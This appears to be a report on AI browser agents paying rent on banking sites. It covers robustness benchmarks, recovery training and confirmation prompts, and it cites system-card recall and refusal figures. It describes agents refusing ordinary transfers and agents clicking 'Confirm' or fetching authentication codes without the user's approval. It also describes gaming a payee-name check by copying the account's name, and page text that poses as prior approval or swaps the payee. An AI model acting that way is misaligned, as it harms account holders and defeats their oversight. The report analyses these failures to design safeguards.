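The software around the model can make a larger difference than these comparisons between models suggest. *RealGUINoise* ran six of its seven agents on GPT-5.5. Two of these, the Android phone agents Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each completed 40.0% of the tasks under normal conditions. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed 25.7% and AppAgent 8.6%. There were only 35 phone tasks, so the gap is six tasks, but agents with the same model and the same starting score can differ in robustness.

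Among the agents for desktop and web tasks, the Self-Operating Computer Agent had the highest success rate on both normal pages (85.6%) and disturbed pages (71.4%). It lost 16.6% of its successes, while OpenManus, which started lower, lost 13.8%. A user would still be better off with the Self-Operating Computer Agent, since it completes more tasks in either condition. A developer choosing an agent for a bank's website should compare success rates on disturbed pages directly, because neither the success rate on normal pages nor the relative loss predicts them on its own.

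AgentHijack is of little help in measuring how much success rates fall when pages change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 4.2% of its tasks and GPT-4o 5.4% before anything went wrong, so their success rates could fall by only a few percentage points, however fragile the models were.

### Recovering, repeating and giving up

Bai and colleagues' student volunteers needed 7.0 steps per task on the normal sites and 10.3 when clicks and typing failed at random. The agents needed 49 to 80 steps on the normal sites and 55 to 83 with the random failures. When buttons required a double click without any indication, the agents averaged 82 to 98 of the 100 steps allowed. Most of those runs also contained exact repetitions, so many agents evidently spent their remaining steps on actions that had already failed.

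The step counts are also a reason for some caution about the benchmark. The agent was already struggling on the normal site, where it took seven times as many steps as a student. Some of the loss under disturbance may come from running out of steps, and a more efficient agent would have had more steps left to recover.

Sun and colleagues observed that their agents also wasted effort because they tended to act as if the computer was working and their own last action had caused any change on the screen. When a simulated accidental click opened a menu, an agent that had been creating a file began to explore the menu. When the network was down or a password was missing, agents kept trying.

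In tests by Kara and colleagues, some agents gave up too soon when they hit network errors. The average WebArena run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent declared the task impossible when refreshing the page would have fixed the error. For a rent payment, a reported failure like this is fairly harmless. A general instruction to refresh would make the agent more persistent, but could also cause a duplicate payment if the error came after the click on "Confirm".

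Agents sometimes recover. To study how, *RealGUINoise* counts the steps one would have to add, remove or replace to turn a normal run of a task into a disturbed one, then divides by the length of the normal run. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about eight edits for a normal run of ten steps. Part of this is ordinary variation between runs. But the most successful agent strayed furthest from its normal path, averaging 1.34, which is consistent with looking again, revising its action and finding another way. AppAgent strayed least and completed the fewest tasks, possibly because it stopped early.

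Detours take an agent through parts of a site that nobody expected it to use. For banking, how often an agent avoids unsafe behavior matters at least as much as how often it succeeds. *RealGUINoise* also records how often an agent avoids actions or consequences that human annotators had marked as unsafe for the task. For Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, this share fell from 98.6% to 78.6% under disturbance, so roughly one disturbed run in five included an unsafe action or consequence. The other desktop and web agents mostly had smaller declines, while AppAgent's share fell from 100% to 54.3%.

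### Training agents to recover

One way to reduce these losses is to train a model on examples of recovery from failures. In the journal version of their paper, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) used their fault-injecting program to generate runs in which an agent met a failure and recovered from it, then further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on those runs. The model's rate of recovery from errors rose by 88.9% in relative terms.

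A relative gain doesn't show how reliable the model became. A rise from 9% to 17% is a gain of 88.9%, and so is a rise from 45% to 85%. The first model would still fail to recover about five times out of six, while the second might be useful. The result does show that a small model can learn much of this recovery behaviour from examples, without a redesigned agent.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) gives absolute figures for a comparable experiment, which trained a larger open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 verified examples of recovery. The share of tasks the model completed in at least one of three attempts on the MyPCBench benchmark rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training the same model on a similar amount of text from ordinary successful runs raised the share to only 13.8%, so additional training alone does not explain the gain.

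The researchers also started the model partway through runs that had already gone wrong. Recovery training raised its score for recognising the error from 19.9% to 35.2%, compared with 23.6% for the control. Complete recovery remained difficult when the model took over late in a run. It is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to an unfamiliar bank website that had just changed, because the test tasks resembled the training tasks and the errors came from the model's own earlier actions.

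A second model that monitors the screen can also help. Sun and colleagues added an "onlooker" that describes each change in a short sentence and checks for known faults before the task begins. Combined with extra training on disturbed desktops, it raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average success rate under disturbance from 18.1% to 22.3%, and its success rate with pop-ups from 10.3% to 21.5%.

Success after a login demand also nearly doubled, but in these cases the onlooker reported the fault and asked for the test environment to be restarted. On a bank's site, a login demand is a security check that the agent should hand to the tenant. Many benchmarks would score that handover as a failure because they judge whether the task ended in the desired state.

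### How small losses add up over a task

A small loss of reliability at each step can become a large loss over a whole task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a task has *n* steps that must all go right, the probability of completing it is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A 20-step task succeeds about 67% of the time when each step is 98% reliable and about 44% of the time when each step is 96% reliable, which is about a third fewer completed tasks.

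The rent payment is shorter, at about six steps, so the same two levels of reliability give success rates of 89% and 78%. But rent is due every month, and the chance that all twelve payments in a year go through without an error is 23% at the higher reliability and 5% at the lower.

The same calculation can be used to estimate per-step reliability from overall success rates. One agent that Chen and colleagues tested took about six steps per task, and its success rate fell from 53.7% to 41.8% when the sites changed version. A fall in per-step reliability from roughly 90% to 87% would be enough to cause that drop. A developer who checked a few clicks after a redesign could easily miss such a difference.

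All of this assumes that the steps are independent, so that an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at another. It also treats every error as final and every step as equally hard. Real tasks break these assumptions, and their success rates can be lower or higher than calculated as a result. Suppose 19 steps of a 20-step task always work and a redesigned date picker works only 20% of the time. The average reliability per step is 96%, but the task succeeds 20% of the time instead of 44%. Or suppose the agent fails at every step in 4% of its runs, perhaps because the page never loads, and makes no mistakes in the rest. The average is again 96%, but 96% of the tasks succeed.

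Agents also complete more tasks when they can recover from errors. If an agent with per-step reliability *p* corrects a share *r* of its errors, its effective reliability per step becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). For example, an agent with 96% reliability that corrects half of its errors does as well as one with 98%, and completes 67% of 20-step tasks instead of 44%. Training an agent to recover can therefore help as much as training it to make fewer mistakes.

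### How far the results apply to banks

The benchmarks show that agents that do well on normal pages can do much worse when something changes, and that obstacles and altered behaviour generally lower success rates more than a new look does. The results are a weaker guide to how often an agent would fail on a bank's website, because researchers chose how severe most of the disturbances were. In the StressWeb tests with unreliable controls, for example, each action had a 35% chance of failing, which is probably much higher than on a real bank's website.

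These success rates also don't account for how often disturbances occur. Suppose one visit in ten involves the kind of trouble simulated in *RealGUINoise*. The most successful agent's average would then fall from 85.6% to about 84.2%, which a user might not notice. A redesign, however, affects every visit from the day the bank releases it, so the loss of nearly a quarter that Chen and colleagues measured is more relevant, though they measured it on software for developers, shops and publishers. None of the five studies compares a real bank's website before and after a redesign, so the size of the loss there is unknown.

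Benchmark designers have a good reason to avoid live websites. If a page changes between two tests, a better score could come from a better agent or an easier page. For *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) therefore run fixed versions of 20 web applications on their own machines and restore the original data before each of 300 tasks. One of the applications, Firefly, manages personal finances and budgets. This setup makes the results repeatable, but it also removes the page changes that a banking agent would have to handle.

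WebArena-Pro gives an idea of how newer models perform on stable pages. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each running in its company's own coding agent, tied for the best result at 62.3%. About a quarter of the tasks require audio or video and about a third involve several applications, so most are harder than a banking task such as paying rent. Still, current agents can fail often even when the page hasn't changed.

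The newest models in the disturbance tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in *RealGUINoise*. Kara and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o, and the models in the StressWeb and SkillShift-Bench tests date from 2025. None of the five tests included the GPT-6 family, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models will probably complete more tasks on disturbed pages, if only because they complete more on normal ones. It is harder to predict whether they will also keep a larger share of their successes when pages change, because the stronger models in StressWeb did little better than the weaker ones on that measure.

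A bank could measure how a redesign affects agents' success rates on its own site fairly cheaply. Before release, it could use test accounts to run the same set of payments on the old and new versions with several current agents. It would need to count wrong payments separately from unfinished ones, since both count as failures in a single success rate.

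## Confirmation prompts on a banking site and who may answer them

A confirmation prompt is often the last chance to stop a mistaken payment. The rent payment can involve three prompts. The agent may ask the tenant whether to go ahead, the bank's website shows its "Confirm payment" dialog, and the bank sends a code to the tenant's phone. People call all three "confirmation", but approving each one means something different.

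### Three kinds of confirmation

A site dialog is a prompt that the website shows and the agent can click. An agent confirmation request is a pause in which the agent asks its user to approve an action before taking it. A bank authentication step is a code, biometric check or app approval that the bank uses to verify the account holder.

| | Site dialog | Agent confirmation request | Bank authentication step |
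|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Confirm payment", with "Cancel" and "Confirm" | "Shall I send €1,250.00 to your landlord?" | A code on the tenant's phone |
| Who asks | The bank, through its website | The agent, or the software that runs it | The bank, usually through a second device |
| Who should answer | The customer, though the site accepts a click from an agent too | The user who set the task | The account holder in person |
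| What "yes" commits | Anything from nothing at all to a payment | Nothing at the bank, but the agent may now take the action | The payment, which the bank then executes |

Banks add dialogs such as "Confirm payment" so that customers stop and reread the details. If an agent treats "Confirm" as just the next button, the bank's records will show that the customer agreed, although no person looked at the payment. An agent should therefore answer a site dialog without asking the user only if the user's instruction already settles the answer and a wrong answer would be easy to undo. The instruction may settle the answer to "Confirm payment", but a mistaken payment is not easy to undo, so the agent should get the user's approval before it clicks.

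Only the user can answer an agent's confirmation request, and must do so through the agent's own interface, not the web page. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* treats only direct instructions from the user as permission, so a line on the page claiming that the customer has already approved the payment does not authorize it. OpenAI's current guidance adds that a model's request to act is not permission either, and tells developers to enforce this in their own software as well as in the model's instructions.

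The account holder should complete the authentication step because it is meant to establish who is paying. An agent with access to the tenant's text messages or email could fetch the code itself, but the bank would then learn only that the agent can read the tenant's messages. The tenant would also lose a chance to check the payment independently. The European rule called dynamic linking ties the code to one amount and one payee, and requires the bank to tell the payer both.

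OpenAI's guidance is slightly more permissive. It classes one-time codes as sensitive data, which an agent may type into a page if the user has specifically approved that use. A tenant could read the code, check the payment and pass the code to the agent. The safeguard still works as long as the tenant reads the message, but typing the six digits into the bank's page themselves would take no longer than giving them to the agent.

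### When an agent should ask

When designing Operator, OpenAI weighed the harm a mistaken action could do against how easily someone could reverse it. Before adding safeguards, the company ran the model on 100 everyday prompts and found 13 errors. Eight could be reversed within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. A reminder takes seconds to correct, but someone has to notice the mistake in time. Similarly, a standing order that an agent sets up by accident is easy to cancel but may go unnoticed for a month.

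A rough formula combines these considerations. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the chance of reversing that loss, and *d* the chance that the user spots the mistake when asked. If an interruption costs the user *c*, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *d* > *c*.

With invented but plausible values for the rent (*p* = 1%, *L* = €1,250, *r* = 20%, *d* = 50%), asking saves €5 on average, far more than half a minute of the tenant's time is likely to be worth. If that half minute is worth €0.50, asking is worthwhile for any payment above €125. The threshold falls when the agent is more likely to be wrong, for example just after a redesign. The formula leaves out that the tenant may want a say in small payments too, because it is their money.

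An agent can't calculate these values reliably at every click, so developers use simpler tests. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which every type of action is labelled in advance. Scrolling is labelled as never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file is labelled as always irreversible and needs the user's approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judge decides whether to ask. These labels are predictable and require little computation, but nearly every important step on a bank's website is a button click. The protection therefore depends on whether the judge interprets the page well enough to tell "Continue" from "Confirm".

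*WebOperator* (2025) classifies actions by their effect instead. It treats opening a menu or ticking a checkbox as safe because these actions change only the temporary state of the page, and submitting a form as destructive because it can change data on the server. In the rent payment, this rule would flag the first "Continue" button as well as "Confirm" if both submit a form. A developer could use the rule as a first filter and exempt steps that lead only to a review page.

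A user may also need to make a choice long before anything irreversible happens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built *Morae*, an agent for blind and low-vision people, after watching four of them use an existing agent for a week. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally cheap products without mentioning the others. Of the requests that agent could in principle carry out, 19% left out necessary details and 13% had several equally valid answers. At each step, Morae generates questions about what the user might have meant and tries to answer them from the request, the page and its earlier actions. If an important question remains open, it pauses and offers the user the options.

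On the bank's website, this test would make the agent pause if the tenant had two saved payees for the landlord, perhaps an old account and a new one. A test based only on irreversibility would let the agent pick one, because selecting a payee is easy to undo, and the tenant would have to spot any mistake at the end. A payment with every detail specified leaves the agent no choice to ask about but still needs approval, so a banking agent needs both tests. Peng and colleagues likewise gave the agent in their field study a separate safety check for steps such as placing an order.

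*MobileGrail* (2026), which trains small safety models for phone agents, has an example that supports checking the payee early. A user allows an agent to share a report only with Alice, but the agent selects Mallory, edits the message and presses "Share". The paper marks the selection of Mallory as the first step to block, because the wrong recipient can already be identified and is easy to replace. In the rent payment, the agent should likewise compare the payee with the instruction as soon as it selects one.

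Approval for the payment itself should come later. Under current OpenAI guidance, agents should do as much safe work as possible and ask immediately before the risky action. If the agent asks at the start, the tenant can approve only a plan, since there is no completed form to check. Sensitive data is an exception. The agent should ask before typing it, because a page can send text to its server before anyone presses a button.

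The guidance sorts actions into three levels.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The final step of changing a password, or bypassing a browser's security warning |
| The agent must ask immediately before acting | Confirming a financial transaction, changing account permissions, or sending something to a third party on the user's behalf |
| The original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user named, or accepting a third party's "are you sure?" warning |

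"Confirm payment" fits two of these levels because it is both an "are you sure?" prompt and the confirmation of a financial transaction. The stricter rule should apply. Otherwise, a bank that adds a warning to its payments would make it easier for an agent to send a payment without asking.

Even a well-timed approval can become outdated if the page changes before the click. Another OpenAI guide includes sample code that rechecks a button's position after approval. If the payee or the amount differs from what the tenant approved, the agent should ask again.

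Some agents ask permission before opening a bank's website. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, the company's browser agent needs permission to access financial sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Google's agent checks each address against a fixed list of sensitive sites, so whether it asks doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Agreeing gives the agent access to balances and past transactions, but shouldn't count as approval of any payment.

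### Refusing, handing over and watching

Besides asking for confirmation, an agent can keep a person involved by refusing the action or handing control to the user. The software around it can also require the user to watch.

The simplest option is for the agent to refuse transactions. In January 2025, OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and barred it from trading stocks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases and financial transactions in all permission modes, even the one that skips approvals. But a logged-in agent has to recognise a payment to refuse it, so a misleading button can lead it to make one. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a stronger limit. That browser couldn't sign in to websites when it launched in 2026, so it would never have reached the tenant's payment form.

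Refusal also blocks actions the user wants. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) proposes a warning and a request for approval when an agent is about to carry data from one website to another. This could be theft, or it could be a user sending their shipping address to a friend. A €1,250.00 transfer to a private person is just as ambiguous, since rent and fraud can look the same on the page. The agent often can't tell which it is, but the user usually can, which is a good reason to ask them.

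In a handover, the user performs the step instead of just approving it. For example, Google's agent may stop at a payment page and show a "Take over task" button. OpenAI designed Operator's underlying model to ask the user to enter login details and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. In Magentic-UI, the user and the agent share one browser, and after taking control, the user tells the agent what has changed.

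Handover has an advantage for payments because the tenant sees the bank's page instead of the agent's description of it. It also prevents the agent from clicking the wrong button after the tenant has approved the right payment. But the tenant has to be present and able to use the page. Peng and colleagues designed Morae for blind users, many of whom turn to an agent because pages are hard to operate. For them, a clear question from the agent may be safer than a handover.

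Watch Mode, which OpenAI introduced with Operator, pauses the agent on certain sensitive websites when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. It lets the user catch mistakes that unfold over several steps, such as an agent filling in a form for the wrong payee. It is much weaker against a single click on "Confirm", because the payment order may reach the bank before the user can react. The software can detect that the user is at the computer, but not whether they are reading the amount. Watch Mode therefore works better alongside an approval request than in place of one.

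### What to do with an unexpected dialog

Rules for known actions don't cover every prompt a bank might show. When an unexpected dialog appears, the agent can follow four steps.

1. Read the whole dialog, including small print, checkboxes and text that requires scrolling. The agent should use both a screenshot and the accessibility tree if it can, because either may miss something. It should not press Escape or the cross in the corner to get the dialog out of the way, since closing a dialog can itself count as an answer.
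2. Classify the dialog by what each button would do. It might affect only the current visit, change a setting or a consent, alter or send a payment, or require proof of identity. If two descriptions fit, the agent should assume the more serious one.
3. Compare that effect with the user's instruction. For the rent payment, this means checking the payee, the amount, the date, the frequency and any extra cost. The agent should also consider whether the dialog contains information that the tenant didn't have when giving the instruction.
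4. Answer, ask or stop. The agent can answer if the effect is easy to undo and agrees with the instruction. It should ask if the dialog would send money, add something new or cast doubt on the payment. It should stop and hand over if the dialog demands proof of identity, looks fraudulent or remains unclear.

The comparison in the third step works only if the instruction stays fixed. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, apply this requirement in Veer, a program that checks a web agent's actions before they happen. Veer updates a record of the website's current state, *S*<sub>*t*</sub>, at every step *t*. It derives a second record, *A*<sub>*u*</sub>, from the user's original instruction *u* and never extends it. Veer can use the page to work out which saved payee "my landlord" refers to, but the page can't add a second payee or a monthly repeat to what the tenant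 has allowed.

Google's browser agent uses a different safeguard. A separate model reviews each proposed action but is given only a description of it, not the unfiltered web page, so malicious text on the page can't reach the reviewer directly. But according to Parker, the reviewer also has less context, so it might miss a fee that appears only in the dialog. Whoever performs the third step needs to read the dialog's content and treat it as information, not as instructions.

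### Hard cases

Seven common situations show how the procedure works in practice.

| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A cookie notice | Decline optional cookies and carry on |
| "Your session is about to expire" | Stay logged in only while working on the task |
| "The payee's name does not match" | Stop and ask the tenant |
| "You made a similar payment today" | Stop and ask the tenant |
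| A new fee | Decline it if a free option meets the request, otherwise ask |
| A pre-ticked standing order | Untick it, then check the form again |
| A "Continue" button that sends the money | Ask before clicking |

The cookie notice is the least serious case, yet companies disagree about it. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* gives accepting a cookie banner as its example of an action that may be risky and require confirmation, presumably because the agent would be consenting to data collection on the user's behalf. The agent can avoid this without interrupting the user by declining optional cookies. If the notice offers no way to decline, the agent can leave it open or ask the user.

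An agent that is halfway through the form can safely respond to a session timeout warning by pressing "Stay logged in", because this commits the tenant to nothing. If the agent is waiting for an answer from a tenant who has gone out, it should let the session end. Banks set these limits to protect unattended accounts, and an agent that keeps extending the session would defeat that protection. Once the session has ended, the tenant should be the one to log in again, because that is an authentication step. The tenant should check the page's address first, since a message that the session has expired may be a fake designed to collect passwords.

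The site may have warned about a similar payment because the tenant paid by hand that morning, an earlier attempt by the agent succeeded, or the tenant had sent the same landlord a deposit. The agent should show the tenant both payments and wait for an answer.

If there is a fee, the agent has to check the alternatives. It can choose a free ordinary transfer over a €1 instant one, since the tenant never asked for speed. But if the rent is due today and the free transfer arrives tomorrow, the tenant has to choose between paying the fee and paying late. If the fee is unavoidable, the tenant needs to know that €1,251.00 will leave the account or, if the bank deducts the fee from the transfer, that the landlord will receive only €1,249.00.

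The pre-ticked standing order is an example of what Yang and colleagues call a task-valid action with an unauthorised consequence. Clicking "Continue" is the right next step, but with the box ticked, it turns a single payment into a monthly one. Blocking the click would leave the rent unpaid, so their program changes the page first. It records what to change, what the result should be, and which of the agent's work to preserve. For the tenant, it removes the tick and keeps the payee, amount and reference. It then checks the page, because a click can fail or reset something else.

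Yang and colleagues tested this on shopping, news, streaming and health applications with deceptive designs, such as unwanted options already selected. On tasks with one such design, the design succeeded against the agent in 4.5% of runs, down from 29.5%. The agent completed 85.2% of tasks without falling for the design, up from 60.2%. With several deceptive designs in the same task, at least one still succeeded in 14.7% of runs. None of these applications was a bank, and a standing-order box may be a convenience rather than a trick, but the same remedy applies.

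A "Continue" button that sends money is the hardest case, because the agent may have no evidence of what the button does. *MobileGrail* gives an example in which a user asks to inspect linked devices but not to unlink any. The agent presses "Unlink", and a confirmation dialog happens to open. A safety model could not have predicted that dialog before the click. The agent should therefore not rely on a dialog it hasn't seen. Once a form contains a payee and an amount, the agent should treat any button with an unknown effect as a commit action and ask the user before pressing it.

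This rule will sometimes make the agent ask an unnecessary question, such as when "Continue" only opens a review page. The agent can avoid most of these questions if the next step is written on the page, or if the tenant has confirmed how this version of the site works. It also must not send several clicks to the browser in one batch, since the batch could include the click that makes the payment. OpenAI advises developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs approval.

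### Payee-name checks

A payee-name check compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. Bank transfers traditionally relied on the account number alone, so money sent to "Anna Keller" would go to a stranger if the account number was a stranger's. Since October 2025, European Union rules have required banks in the euro area to offer this check, called Verification of Payee, free for transfers in euros. Large British banks introduced a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020.

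The check happens before the tenant authorises the payment. The tenant's bank sends the landlord's name and account number to the landlord's bank, which compares the name with its records and returns one of four results.

| Result | What the tenant's bank shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name matches | Carry on to the usual approval |
| Close match | The name on the account, such as "Anna Kellner" | Show the tenant both names and ask |
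| No match | A warning, usually without the real name | Stop and ask the tenant to contact the landlord |
| Check not possible | A notice that the bank couldn't verify the name | Tell the tenant that nobody has checked the name |

Customers can usually continue despite a warning, and sometimes they should. The landlord may have married, or may collect rent through a company with a different name. But the bank would also report a mismatch if someone had sent the tenant a false message with "new" account details. The agent can't tell from the page which of these has happened, but the tenant can find out by calling the landlord on a number they already had.

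After a close match, an agent trained to complete tasks might copy the name on the account into the form and run the name check again to get a perfect match. The warning would disappear, but the money would still go to the same account. The agent should never edit a payee's name to satisfy the check. If it overrides the warning without asking, the tenant may also have a weaker claim to a refund.

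A match shows only that the account belongs to the person named in the form, who may not be the landlord. If a malicious message leads the agent to replace both the name and the account number, the new details can still match. Even after a match, the agent has to check that the payee is the one the tenant meant.

### Whether an earlier instruction can count as approval

A tenant who tires of answering the same question might tell the agent, "Pay my rent every month." This instruction comes from the user, not from text on a page, so the agent can take it as what the tenant wants. It is less clear whether the instruction also approves each payment in advance.

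There is a reasonable case for letting an agent answer confirmation prompts for a recurring payment that the account holder has already approved. People already use standing orders and direct debits to approve recurring payments once, and few would want to confirm the same rent payment every month. Frequent requests can also lead people to approve without reading. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that account holders should, under certain conditions, be able to authorise an automated agent to use privileges they already have. The permission would be revocable and limited in scope, and the agent would act as the user's representative. A monthly rent payment seems to fit that description well.

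One argument against letting an agent confirm monthly rent payments is that an agent doesn't work like a standing order. A bank stores a standing order as a fixed payee and amount and repeats it without interpreting anything. An agent reads the website again each month, so it can select the wrong payee even after five correct payments. The tenant's circumstances may also change. If the landlord raises the rent to €1,290.00, "my rent" could mean the old amount or the new one, and if the tenant has moved out, they may owe nothing.

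OpenAI's guidance opposes standing approval for payments. It requires an agent to ask for confirmation immediately before a financial transaction, whatever the original request. An agent may combine several risky actions in one question only if they are imminent and well defined, so one question could not cover next year's rent payments. The right to delegate that Zhang and Xu propose would not let an agent circumvent authentication or payment security either, so the bank could still demand a code every month.

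Existing features that resemble standing permission don't settle whether an agent may confirm a recurring payment. Magentic-UI can save the plan from a completed task and run it again, but the plan records how to do the task, not whether the user still wants it done. Anthropic's browser agent has an option to "always allow actions on this site", which covers every kind of permitted action there and so is far broader than permission for a monthly rent payment. Anthropic warns that the agent may take unintended actions on such a site. Even with this option on, the agent asks before actions such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and the ban on financial transactions still applies.

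A workable compromise is to let the monthly instruction authorise the agent to prepare the payment but not to make it. The agent could fill in the form on the first of each month and ask the tenant once to confirm, which takes a few seconds. If a developer wanted to allow payments without that confirmation, software outside the model should enforce the limits: one saved account number, exactly €1,250.00, one payment per calendar month, and an end date. Anything outside these limits, including a warning from the bank, would require the tenant's approval again.

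For a fixed rent, however, the tenant can avoid the problem with a standing order. The agent can help set it up, and the tenant can check and authenticate it once. The bank then pays the rent each month, and no agent has to read a page or interpret a dialog until the rent changes.

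## How often agents stop and ask before acting

Ideally, an agent would ask the user before every payment and not interrupt them while it fills in the form. Three measures together describe how close an agent comes to this. Confirmation recall is the share of cases needing the user's approval in which the agent asks for it. The unauthorised-transaction rate is the share of test tasks in which the agent completes a transaction the user didn't authorise. The rate of needless questions is the share of harmless steps before which the agent asks for approval.

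Suppose a bank has an agent pay the rent 100 times from a test account. Each run has six steps, and only the click on "Confirm" needs approval, so the agent should ask at 100 steps and continue without asking at the other 500. It asks before 95 of the "Confirm" clicks. Of the five payments it sends without asking, four are correct and one goes to the wrong payee. In two other runs, it asks to pay the landlord, gets approval, and then pays someone else.

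| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | Asks before 95 of 100 payments | 95% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 3 of 100 runs | 3% |
| Needless questions | Asks before 50 of 500 harmless steps | 10% |

The four correct payments lower the agent's recall, but they probably don't count as unauthorised because the tenant requested them. The two payments that went to someone else after approval are unauthorised, even though they don't affect recall. The agent asks before only a tenth of the harmless steps, but most steps are harmless, so about a third of its 145 questions are needless.

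An agent can easily score perfectly on a single measure. It can reach 100% recall by asking before every click, or avoid all unauthorised payments by refusing to make any.

### Operator and the 90% estimate

In OpenAI's early test of Operator without safeguards, described above, the agent made 13 errors on 100 tasks, five of them serious or hard to reverse. Those five were the misdirected email, the misdated medication reminder, two cases of email labels wrongly removed in bulk, and one wrong item in a food order. None involved a bank. Because five is a small count, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

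The company then measured confirmation recall on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. With its safeguards in place, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI put the resulting reduction in risk at about 90%, without giving the calculation, but simple arithmetic comes close. If the agent asks in 92% of cases and every question prevents the error, the number of serious errors left per 100 tasks is

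5 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.4,

which is a reduction of 92%.

The unstated assumption is that the user catches every error the agent asks about. If the user catches only a share *d* of them, 5 × (1 − 0.92*d*) errors remain.

| Errors the user catches when asked | Serious errors left per 100 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 92% |
| 80% | 1.3 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 46% |
| 25% | 3.9 | 23% |

Reducing errors by 90% requires users to catch about 98% of them. Whether they do depends on what the agent shows them and whether they read it. If a user catches half, raising recall from 92% to 100% would lower the remaining errors only from 2.7 to 2.5. Helping the same user catch 80%, with recall still at 92%, would lower them to 1.3.

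The arithmetic also depends on the agent being as likely to ask when it is wrong as when it is right, which is doubtful. An agent that mistakes "Confirm" for a harmless navigation button has no reason to ask before clicking it and sending the payment.

### The agents that followed in 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on its reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test and reported a recall of 94%, or about 12 more of the 607 tasks than before. The new version asked before every financial transaction in the set. ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research and coding tools, came out two months later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it had an overall recall of 91.0% and again asked before every financial transaction.

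Recall seems to have dropped from 94% to 91%, but the later document also restates the scores of the two older agents.

| Agent | Recall at release | Recall as restated in July 2025 | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% | No separate score |
| Operator, based on o3 | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

On the restated figures, ChatGPT agent was only 1.1 percentage points behind its predecessor. The test or its grading had presumably changed between system cards, so scores are safe to compare only when one card reports them side by side. OpenAI also calls the 91.0% recall an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, which probably means the agent did ask and the grader missed it. If that were true of half the recorded failures, the true recall would be 95.5%.

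A score of 100% is also less conclusive when the number of cases is small. Operator's 607 tasks average about 30 per category. If financial transactions made up one category of average size, an agent that fails to ask about one payment in ten could still score 100%. Some of the later tests must have been larger, because ChatGPT agent scored 99.9% on high-stakes communications, which requires at least several hundred attempts even with only one failure.

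### Refusing transfers altogether

In 2025, these agents were supposed to refuse some payments outright, so OpenAI also measured refusals. The first Operator refused 94% of artificially generated examples of high-risk tasks, including banking transactions. The ChatGPT agent card reports that, in a test of high-stakes financial activities such as transfers between accounts, ChatGPT agent refused 89%, compared with 92% for the first Operator and 98% for the version based on o3.

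The newest of the three agents was therefore the most likely to go along with a transfer. This doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous, because an agent that fails to refuse a transfer may still ask before sending the money. ChatGPT agent asked before every financial transaction in its confirmation test. The two tests may have covered different kinds of payment, though. Buying from a shop is a financial transaction, but it looks quite different from filling in a bank's transfer form.

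With a refusal rate of 89%, the agent would hardly ever pay the tenant's rent. The score measures how well an agent follows a rule against transfers. OpenAI's current guidance to developers instead tells the agent to prepare the payment and ask before confirming it, so refusing an ordinary rent payment is a failure under that guidance.

### Confirmation scores in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was giving its models the confirmation rules as a written policy in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the company can update such a policy quickly when it finds a problem, and that developers can adapt it to their own products. The card reports recall for three kinds of action.

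| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 100% | 98% | 94% |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the smallest, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at asking before it acts. There has also been little progress on general confirmations, where the three earlier models in the same comparison, starting with GPT-5.2, scored between 91% and 94%.

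If a recall of 98% applied to the rent, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one of a year's twelve payments went out without the agent asking. Most of those payments would be correct. With the 1% error rate assumed in the earlier example, the chance of a wrong payment that the agent never asked about is roughly 0.24% a year. If the tenant catches half of the errors, the chance of a wrong payment that the tenant approves by mistake is about 5.9%. At this level of recall, most of the remaining risk comes from questions that fail to reveal the mistake. This comparison assumes that errors and missed questions are unrelated, but a misread button can cause both.

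### Unauthorised transactions in tests built to provoke them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a different kind of test, based on what agents did in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales tools. OpenAI deliberately included ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe way to finish. The company ran each model with and without the written confirmation policy, which users get by default.

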